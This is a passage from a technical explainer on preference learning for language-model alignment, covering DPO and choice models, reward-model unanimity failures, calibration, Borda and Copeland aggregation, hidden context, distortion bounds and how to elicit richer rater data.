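| DPO, pairs | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| DPO, top-two rankings split into pairs | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
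| Multinomial logit, best choice | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
| Mallows, best choice | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% | 67.6% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

SimPO and IPO are variants of DPO. SimPO drops the base model from the loss and adjusts for length, while IPO uses a squared loss. The full comparison also included CPO, ORPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF, KTO and R-DPO, none of which beat DPO on any of the four measures.

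Tang and Feng report that their best method beats IPO, the strongest outside baseline, by 19.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval. They leave DPO and SimPO out of that comparison because they count both as special cases of RCPO. Against DPO, the lead is 12.8 points without the length adjustment and less than one point with it. Longer answers therefore probably account for much of the gain.

The clearest test of the choice model is the comparison of DPO with Mallows on pairs, because both use the same form of data. The Mallows version did better on three measures and slightly worse on the length-adjusted one. But its loss, unlike DPO's, has an upper limit. It also weights prompts differently, and after smoothing it is no longer exactly the Mallows likelihood. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, even if the Mallows model described the rater badly.

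Neither the Mallows model nor the multinomial logit describes this rater well. A reward model gives a response the same score every time, so its choices have none of the random variation that both choice models assume. The experiment shows which loss trains a better policy on such data, but it gives little evidence about which choice model people's choices follow. No people judged the final results either.

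Results also depended on the form of the preference data. Replacing DPO on pairs with the multinomial logit on best choices raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 7.8 points but barely changed the adjusted one. Adding the second choice improved all four results for the Mallows model but lowered three of the four for the multinomial logit. In sets of five responses, recording more than two choices made no clear difference.

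Surprisingly, splitting the top-two rankings into pairs scored 9.2 points lower on AlpacaEval than using the multinomial logit on the same rankings, and did worse even than DPO on ordinary pairs. Lost information is unlikely to be the main reason, because splitting rankings that follow Plackett–Luce loses only a little. The main reason might be repeated training on the same responses, which caused InstructGPT's reward model to overfit.

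Tang and Feng tested only the top-two Mallows version on two other base models. With Gemma-2-9B-it, it scored 59.8% on AlpacaEval to DPO's 56.1%, but after the length adjustment it scored 55.6% to DPO's 58.0%. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it clearly won on both AlpacaEval measures but scored 16.9% on Arena-Hard, below SimPO's 19.3%.

### When a shared score reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model can generalise because it computes all its scores with one function. If raters prefer answers about South Africa that include a reminder to check a current source, the model can also score answers about Brazil higher when they include a similar reminder. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model must generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part.

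Sharing a function also ties the scores together, so improving the fit for some responses can worsen it for others. This matters for unanimity, the requirement that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Bradley–Terry meets this requirement when every response has its own free score and raters compare all pairs equally often. It then ranks responses by total wins, and a response that everyone prefers to another wins more comparisons in total.

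Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this guarantee fails for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. A linear layer on top of a frozen language model computes such a reward. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

An example adapted from their proof shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model scores four responses, P, Q, R and S, and its only inputs are their length and accuracy, measured relative to R. Two thirds of raters value both accuracy and length, and treat 100 extra words as worth one point of accuracy. The other third only want short answers. S is R with a two-word error removed, so it is slightly shorter and more accurate, and everyone prefers it to R. The last column shows the result of fitting the reward model to all the raters' comparisons with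 the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Response | Extra length (hundreds of words) | Extra accuracy (points) | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 3 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.005 |

The fitted reward puts R above S, although every rater preferred S. It gives a weight of 0.28 to each 100 words and only 0.003 to each point of accuracy. This happens because raters split two to one on every other pair, so the best fit has moderate gaps between P, Q and the two short responses, and a reward based almost entirely on length produces those gaps. R and S differ so little that putting them in the wrong order adds only about 0.003 to the loss, compared with scoring them equally. Adding more raters with the same mix of preferences would not change the result.

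More flexible reward functions can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided that the networks' weights have a suitable limit. The proofs use two nearly identical responses and arrange the others so that the best-fitting function slopes the wrong way between those two. For polynomials of degree $d$, this takes $d(d+1)+2$ responses, or eight for a quadratic.

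These theorems prove that failures can occur but don't show that they are common. For each kind of function, some set of responses makes it fail, but a more flexible function may handle that set correctly. Large reward models also usually learn their features during training instead of keeping them fixed, and a large group of raters will rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace raters. A response could then be both less helpful and more harmful than another and still receive a higher reward.

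Choosing which responses to compare can help linear rewards respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under certain assumptions, they do so if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same size and point equally often in every direction. The example above is far from meeting the size condition, since P and R differ about 80 times as much as R and S. Even with data that meets both conditions, the reward can contradict a majority.

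Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, change the fitting method instead. They let each response's reward differ from the linear formula by its own small amount, called slack, so that the rewards respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. Slack exists only for responses in the training data, so only the linear part can score new text. They therefore penalise the linear part for each pair it puts in the wrong order. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, this linear part broke 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences in total than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit. Such reversals therefore occur in real data, although the combined figure doesn't show how many were of unanimous preferences. The paper also reports an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which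 can be corrected without changing the theorem.

### Do the scores behave like choice probabilities?

A reward model can order responses correctly and still be wrong about how strongly raters prefer one to another. It is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often raters prefer each response, so that when it predicts a 70% preference for a response, raters prefer that response about 70% of the time.

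Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Most prompts in this benchmark have one correct response and three wrong ones. The researchers converted each model's four scores into Plackett–Luce probabilities that each response was the best. They then grouped the predictions into ten bands and averaged the gap between the predicted probability and the share of predictions that were correct.

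Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a less reliable sign that the answer is correct.

This is only indirect evidence about choice probabilities, because the benchmark compares the scores with an answer key instead of with raters' choices. If 70% of people prefer B to C, a reward model that predicts 70% describes their preferences correctly, but the benchmark gives it no credit for that. The formula in the paper's appendix is also a problem because it divides each raw reward by the sum of the four rewards without exponentiating them first. Taken literally, this doesn't give Plackett–Luce probabilities for a Bradley–Terry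 reward model, and negative rewards could produce negative "probabilities". The formula may just be a notation error, but it makes the exact results harder to interpret.

Unlike accuracy, calibration also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged but turns a predicted preference of 70% into 84.5%. In policy training, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error therefore corrects for rewards that are uniformly too large or too small, but not for a model that is overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others.

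The same study includes a more direct test on rankings of six German political parties and of 15 films. Plackett–Luce and Mallows models were generally poorly calibrated on both. Separate classifiers for each pair of items gave the best-calibrated pairwise predictions, partly because the researchers had added a calibration step. But when they fitted Plackett–Luce scores to those predictions, calibration became poor. This suggests that forcing the pairs onto a single scale caused much of the miscalibration, although errors in the separate classifiers could also have made their predictions inconsistent with one another.

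Perfect calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee correct probabilities for rankings. Suppose all six rankings of three items are equally common, so each has a probability of 1/6. A model that gives one ranking and its reverse a probability of 1/3 each, and the other four 1/12 each, correctly predicts 50% for every pair but gives every ranking the wrong probability.

### Near-certain preferences

Scores are most sensitive to small changes in preference rates when preferences are nearly unanimous. Suppose raters prefer A to B 99% of the time and C to B 99% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts an even split between A and C. If the true preference for A over B is 99.9%, the predicted preference for A over C rises to 91%. If both preferences started at 60% instead, the same increase of 0.9 percentage points would move the prediction only from 50% to 50.9%.

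In general, a small change in the preference for A over B changes the predicted preference for A over C by a factor of

$$\frac{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}.$$

The denominator approaches zero as $p_{AB}$ approaches 0 or 1. In the example, the factor is about 25 when $p_{AB}$ is 99% and about 1 when it is 60%. Plackett–Luce has the same problem because it gives the same probabilities for pairs. The choice of link function also matters here, though it hardly matters for moderate preferences. Thurstone's model predicts 78% for A over C instead of 91%.

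Ordinary amounts of data can't settle such cases. If the true preference for A is 99.9%, 100 raters will all choose A about 90% of the time. If it is 99%, they will all choose A about 37% of the time. The two preferences differ by 2.3 on the reward scale, which policy training with $\beta = 0.1$ would turn into a factor of about ten billion in the policy's odds.

Near-certain preferences are also common in training data because a pair judged by only one rater is recorded as a 100% preference, whatever other raters would have said. DPO can always lower its loss on such a pair by widening the gap between the two outputs' implicit rewards, which drives the loser's probability towards zero relative to the winner's. A larger $\beta$ slows this down but doesn't limit it. Separate reward models also tend to widen the gap, but as long as training stops at a finite reward, the penalty still limits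 how far the policy moves.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe IPO as a response to this overfitting. In their version, the loss is

$$\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - 1\big)^2,$$

which is smallest when the gap is exactly 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy then raises the odds of the winner by a factor of about 22,000 and has no reason to go further. A fixed target prevents runaway gaps, but it also asks for the same gap whether the winner is slightly or vastly better. In Tang and Feng's comparison, where the rater was a reward model that never changed its mind, IPO did worse than DPO on all four measures. Avoiding infinite gaps was evidently not enough to produce a better policy there.

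## What one set of scores means when raters disagree

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and every rater always chooses according to their ranking. A majority then prefers A to each of the other two responses. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives B the highest score.

| Preference | Raters | Bradley–Terry fit |
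| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |

B's score is only 0.31 above A's, but with a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy is about 21 times as likely to give B as A if the base model gives them equal probability.

As in the earlier example with equal comparison counts, B comes first because it has the highest average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of B and C, for an average of 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 0.7. C averages 0.2. These averages are called Borda scores, and the fitted scores always rank the responses in the same order if each response has its own free score.

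### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Fix a prompt, and suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution $D$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, counting a response against itself as one half. The Borda score is

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

With unlimited data, the proof takes three steps.

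1. As before, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins at the best fit. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))] = \text{Borda}(y)$.
2. Define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$, the win rate that the model predicts for a response with score $t$. Step 1 then reads $f(r(y)) = \text{Borda}(y)$. The function $f$ is the same for every response, because all of them face rivals from the same distribution.
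3. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so $f$ is too. A response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof doesn't require any rater to follow a Bradley–Terry model, but it does require finite scores. Each response's score must also be free to vary independently of the others, which a shared network doesn't allow. The proof establishes only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

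Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 1 to Zermelo's chess paper. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and all of them assumed the model had generated the data. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues relates the fitted order to Borda voting in nearly the form above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to training language models. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO also follows this rule, raising the probability of responses, relative to the base model, in the order of their Borda scores.

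So a developer who pools the raters' preferences has chosen a voting rule, even if unintentionally. An and Du (2026) make the same point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* about designers who intend to stay neutral between ways of combining preferences.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the underlying problem *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. The rater's identity is the obvious example, but the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and the instructions the rater was following also count.

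Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users come from high-income families, most of the feedback will favour other content, and training will make the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose seeing the information is worth 10 points to a student who needs it and −1 point to everyone else, because it annoys them. Showing it to all users then gains an average of 1.2 points per user, although four in five prefer not to see it.

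Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted scores still rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on that noise. Hidden context can distort this order when raters agree about some responses and split over others, as they do over the Pell Grant.

The problem can arise even when majorities agree with average utility, as well as when a majority outvotes a minority that cares more. In the opening example, suppose the 60% group values A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and the 40% group values them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 1.8, 1.4 and 0.4. Average utility and every majority agree on the order A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry fit still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

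### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the dissenting votes as noise. In the example, the training data then show A beating B and C in every comparison and B always beating C, so with the usual penalty on large scores the model ranks A first.

The Copeland rule ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. If one response beats every other by majority vote, it always ranks first. But the rule gives a 51% majority the same weight as unanimity. Collecting a single vote per pair doesn't erase the size of the majority in this way, because when raters split 60–40, the single votes across a large dataset still split 60–40.

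As a result, whether A or B gets the top reward depends on a data-cleaning choice that seems clerical. I expect that few developers who take majority votes think of doing so as changing the voting rule.

### For and against Borda

Borda's advantage is that it rewards broad acceptability. In the example, every rater ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. B may well be the better answer for a single chatbot that has to serve everyone.

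The corresponding objection is that Borda can favour bland responses. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of people who read summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third mildly prefers medium, valuing it at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but medium has the highest Borda score if each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

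The margin in that example is tiny, though. Medium summaries have an average win rate of 50.3% against the other two, which average 49.8% each. Their fitted reward is only 0.013 higher, which at $\beta = 0.1$ makes medium summaries about 14% more likely than either of the others.

More awkwardly, the order depends on which responses the developer happened to sample, as already seen with uneven comparison counts. In the opening example, B leads because it always beats C, and if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A overtakes B. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, since every extra copy of C changes the mix of responses that A and B are compared with.

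They also looked for the effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated rewards separately for Republicans, Democrats and people who lean to neither party. Borda ranked the third answer highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while the average reward was highest for "not at all likely". Moderately changing how the alternatives were sampled also changed Borda's winner. The effect does appear in these calculations, but the evidence is indirect because respondents were describing their own plans rather than comparing responses to a prompt.

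Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group pretends to rank C above B, the Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models inherit this weakness.

### What single votes leave open

Both Borda and Copeland ignore how much each rater cares. An alternative is to choose the response with the highest average utility, and Shirali and colleagues give an argument for doing so. Comparisons never determine the zero point of a rater's utilities, so it has to be set arbitrarily. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average orders responses in a way that doesn't depend on where the zero points are set. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off rater, for instance, can select a different response when someone adds ten to all of one rater's utilities.

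Unfortunately, one comparison per rater cannot identify average utility, however many raters there are. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which rater $i$ values A above B. If each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, the votes reveal

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(\Delta_i)\big],$$

whereas the target is $\mathbb{E}_i[\Delta_i]$. The logistic curve flattens out, so a strong preference adds less to the vote than its size warrants.

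Suppose a tenth of raters value A 4 points above B, and the rest value B about 0.215 points above A. The votes split evenly, but the average utility of A is 0.21 points higher. If A and B are swapped, the votes still split evenly, but B has the higher average utility. The votes also split evenly if all raters are indifferent. A developer with one vote from each of a billion raters could not tell these three populations apart.

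The problem is worse when raters always choose the output they value more, because their votes then don't show how much more they value it. In the opening example, raising the 60% group's value for B from 1 to 2.9 leaves every ranking and vote unchanged but lifts B's average from 1.4 to 2.54, above A's 1.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that turns such comparisons into one fixed set of scores can always recover the order of average utilities.

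Even the Bradley–Terry model measures a rater's utilities in units of that rater's own noise, so a rater who answers consistently looks like one who cares a lot. Adding up utilities across raters assumes that these units are the same for everyone.

### How much average utility can be lost

If a method can't always find the best response, we need to know how far short it can fall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with *distortion*, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that some population gets only a quarter of the average utility it could have had.

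They give every rater utilities between 0 and 1. A rater prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x) - u(y)))$, where a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for this number, which here already stands for the penalty.) When each rater gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

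Borda's distortion is at most the square of this expression, so the same bound holds for an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward with no penalty on the policy. The last two columns of the table give values for the bounds.

| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for Borda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
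| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Noisier raters make the problem easier. When $\eta$ is small, votes are noisier and the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so vote shares track average utilities. We can learn little more from a vote than which response the rater prefers when $\eta$ is large.

The lower bound comes from a population much like the tenth of raters above. With $\eta = 5$, about 2.5% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Votes on every pair then split evenly, so a method can pick out the special response only by luck. Its average utility is 0.025, against 0.0098 for any other, which gives the ratio of 2.53.

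With those numbers, the average loss is about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound can still be large because distortion is a ratio, and its worst cases can involve populations that get little from any response. But the choice matters enormously to the 2.5%, as in the Pell Grant problem.

For large $\eta$, Borda's worst case is at least about $\eta$, twice the minimum. It becomes far worse when a penalty keeps the policy near the base model. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three responses, X, Y and Z. In a version with $\eta = 10$, nearly all raters value X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, but two in every 10,000 value Y at 1 and the others at 0. The base model almost never gives Z, so the penalty leaves the policy a choice between X and Y. Raters would choose X over Y 73% of the time, but almost all the comparisons in the data are against Z. Y beats Z about 2.5 times in 10,000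 and X beats it about 2.2 times, so Y gets the higher reward even though its average utility is a five-hundredth of X's.

In general, this distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$, and it has no limit if the developer can choose pairs in a correlated way. The example relies on comparisons that look very different from the base model's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the comparisons match that output, as they roughly do when raters compare fresh samples from the model in training.

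They also warn about leaderboards, because Chatbot Arena fits its scores the same way and shows new and highly ranked systems more often. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower bound exactly, with or without the penalty. Without using scores, it trains a policy to do at least as well as any rival policy in head-to-head comparisons.

### Changing the reward model

The smallest change keeps one reward for everybody and lets raters differ in reliability. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap by a factor $s(x)$ that depends on information $x$ about the rater, such as age or education:

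$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(s(x)\,[r(y) - r(z)]\big).$$

The method alternates between gradient steps on the reward and on the factor. The convergence proof assumes that both are linear in known features and that the starting values are close to the true ones. The method also produces confidence intervals for the rewards.

A model with a factor for each rater suits cases where raters differ in expertise or attention. A factor near zero means that the rater answers at random, and a negative one means that the rater tends to choose the worse response. The model would be a bad choice for the Pell Grant example, because low-income students who keep voting against the majority could get a negative factor, and the model would then count their votes as evidence for the majority's view.

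Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model return a distribution of utilities for each response. In one version it is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the predicted preference is

$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right).$$

In another, the model gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced utility values for a response. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context affects the response's utility.

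They tested both on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A model trained on the pooled data gets no information about which standard raters used. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The last column shows how often each model's scores matched raters' helpfulness judgments on harmless prompts.

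| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
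| Separate values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions score a response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. All of the benefit comes from scoring this way, because the distributional models did worse than the standard one when they used the mean instead. The models did detect the mixture of standards. In the normal version, the response text explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

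Caution makes sense when the disagreement is about harm. When it is about taste, caution makes blandness worse, because a response that some people love and others dislike has a wide distribution, with low scores in the bottom 1%. The distributions also don't separate disagreement from noise or record which raters liked what.

A mixture model does keep track of that, by assuming that raters belong to a few types, each with its own scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not in general a Bradley–Terry model, so a mixture can represent preferences that a single set of scores cannot. In the opening example, two types in the proportions 60 to 40 reproduce every vote exactly. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual method, which clusters raters by demographics or past choices and fits one reward model per cluster. They also describe an alternative that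 skips the clustering and looks for a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the observed shares. The developer can then offer several answers, pick the model that suits a given user, or sample from the mixture.

The types of rater are hard to identify from single anonymous votes. Suppose every pair among A, B and C splits the vote evenly. Half the raters may rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, so that B is the compromise. Or half may rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A, so that C is the compromise. The votes are identical in the two cases. A mixture model fitted to them would return some answer, but other answers would fit the votes equally well.

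### Asking more of each rater

The developer can tell those populations apart from two answers, as long as it records that the same person gave both. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) generalizes this result. It assumes that each response has known features, that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of those features, and that each rater's weight vector has length 1. Under these assumptions, two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of preferences. A developer can then use that distribution to pursue goals other than the highest average utility, such as avoiding responses that leave some people very badly off.

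Under the same assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to maximise average utility. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the fixed length prevents any rater from caring more overall than another, which rules out the small, intense minorities that Gölz and colleagues use. We cannot tell from single votes whether real raters care equally overall.

Shirali and colleagues use linked answers more modestly. DPO in effect replaces the average of $\sigma(\Delta_i)$ with $\sigma$ of the average $\Delta_i$, which is accurate only if raters' gaps are similar. A second label from the same rater makes it possible to correct the error approximately. They also studied the case in which every type of rater judges every pair. A loss that finds the optimal policy exists in that case, but they prove that any such loss can use only the pairs on which all types agree. Training a separate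 reward model for each type makes use of the other pairs too, but takes more computing and storage.

Another option is to ask raters to pick the best of three responses. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that the utilities of different responses follow a joint normal distribution across the population and can be correlated. If people who like A also tend to like B, then B is a good response to offer a user who chose A. Pairwise choices can't reveal these correlations when all the average utilities are equal, because raters then split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are.

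Choices from three do reveal it. If the three utilities are independent and equally variable, each response is the favourite of a third of raters. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, C is the favourite of 43%, and A and B of 29% each. The step from choices to rankings is a subtraction:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \succ C) - P(B \text{ is best of the three}).$$

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine all the averages and correlations, apart from changes that affect no choice. For $n$ responses, only on the order of $n^2$ of the possible triples are needed, up to logarithmic factors. They also report better personalisation on several real datasets. However, they assume normality, which rules out, for example, a population with two sharply separate camps.

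Developers could also record how long raters take. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice. Choices then follow the logistic curve, and stronger preferences produce faster answers. In a standard version, a rater who would pick the same side 99.8% of the time decides about three times as fast as an indifferent one. When the vote is even, slow answers therefore suggest that raters are indifferent, while quick answers suggest two opposed groups.

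Under this model, a developer can recover the population's average preference from choices and response times together, without any record of who answered. The raters must share one boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious, but the developer doesn't need to know where it is. Standard datasets for language models don't yet include response times. When they do, much of the time will be spent reading, so it may be hard to tell whether a rater was slow because the responses were long or because the choice was hard.

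The most direct way to separate noise from lasting disagreement is to ask each rater the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) measures lasting disagreement as the variance between raters in their chance of choosing a given response, and shows that this equals the covariance across raters between their first and second answers. For a 70–30 vote, the covariance is 0 if every rater has the same 70% chance of choosing the majority response, and 0.21 if every rater always chooses the same response. Letting raters abstain shows how many would rather choose neither response. So far, Saravanan and colleagues have tested their estimates only on simulated data that match the theory.

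Measuring average utility takes more repeats. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (October 2026), Aiyer and Shao rank AI systems by average utility over users and tasks, without assuming anything about how one user's utilities relate to another's. Each user compares the same two systems on the same task $d$ times. If the smallest gap in average utility between two systems is $\Delta$, then $d$ must be of order $\log(1/\Delta)$, and that many repeats is enough.

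The obvious method needs far more, on the order of $1/\Delta^2$. It estimates each user's utility gap by maximum likelihood, keeps the estimate between −1 and 1, and averages over users. When a user's true gap is 1, errors can only go downwards, and averaging over more users doesn't remove that bias. One of the better methods replaces the usual estimate with

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k,$$

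where $W$ is the number of wins in $d$ tries and $H_0 = 0$. For a user who prefers the first system 70% of the time, the true log-odds are 0.85. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate averages 0.40 after one answer, 0.71 after three and 0.84 after ten. The bias shrinks exponentially, which is where the logarithm comes from.

No method can do fundamentally better, because $d$ answers per user determine only the first $d$ moments of the distribution of users' choice probabilities, and two populations can share all of those moments but have opposite average preferences. But not every user has to answer $d$ times. A randomised version draws the number of repeats for each user and needs only a constant number on average, which was between 1 and 2.24 in simulations with five systems. In tests based on Arena votes, the obvious method got worse when Aiyer and Shao chose a harder mix of tasks with the same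 average utilities, but the better methods did not.

All of this assumes that a user's repeated answers are independent, but people remember their earlier answers. A user who just repeats their first answer will look completely certain, and so will seem to care far more than they do. Users would also have to put up with answering the same question repeatedly. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, even counting votes on different prompts.

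## How similar responses and the choice set distort the scores

Suppose an AI system guesses people's favourite pets, and half of its raters like dogs while the other half like cats. The raters split evenly between the guesses "dog" and "cat". When "feline" is added, the dog lovers still pick "dog" and the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. A multinomial logit with equal scores for all three guesses predicts a third each.

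Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, use this example against Luce's axiom. The axiom holds that for any two responses $x$ and $y$, and any two sets $S$ and $S'$ that contain both,

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid S')}{P(y \mid S')}.$$

Here the odds of "dog" against "cat" changed from 1:1 to 2:1. No scores can reproduce that change, because a multinomial logit satisfies the axiom whatever its scores are. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that no other choice model satisfies the axiom.

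The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers used a red bus and a blue bus instead. The objection applies especially to text, since one can reword almost any response without changing its meaning.

### Arrow's condition

Voting theorists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition, which comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. It requires that when a rule combines individual rankings into a collective one, the collective order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two. Luce's axiom, by contrast, is a claim about how often people choose things, so it can be true or false of them.

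The example of the dog and cat lovers violates Luce's axiom even though nobody changes their mind about dogs and cats. The Bradley–Terry fit violates Arrow's condition in the earlier example where 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A scores higher than B when they are the only two responses, but adding C puts B first, even though every rater still orders A and B as before. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example in which adding a third colour reverses the learned ranking of the other two.

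If raters' choices satisfied Luce's axiom across all the responses, Bradley–Terry would be the right model, and with enough data the fitted gap between A and B would be the same whatever else the dataset contained. So, given enough data, a third response can reverse the fitted order of A and B only if the raters' choices don't fit the model.

### When the majority's favourite loses

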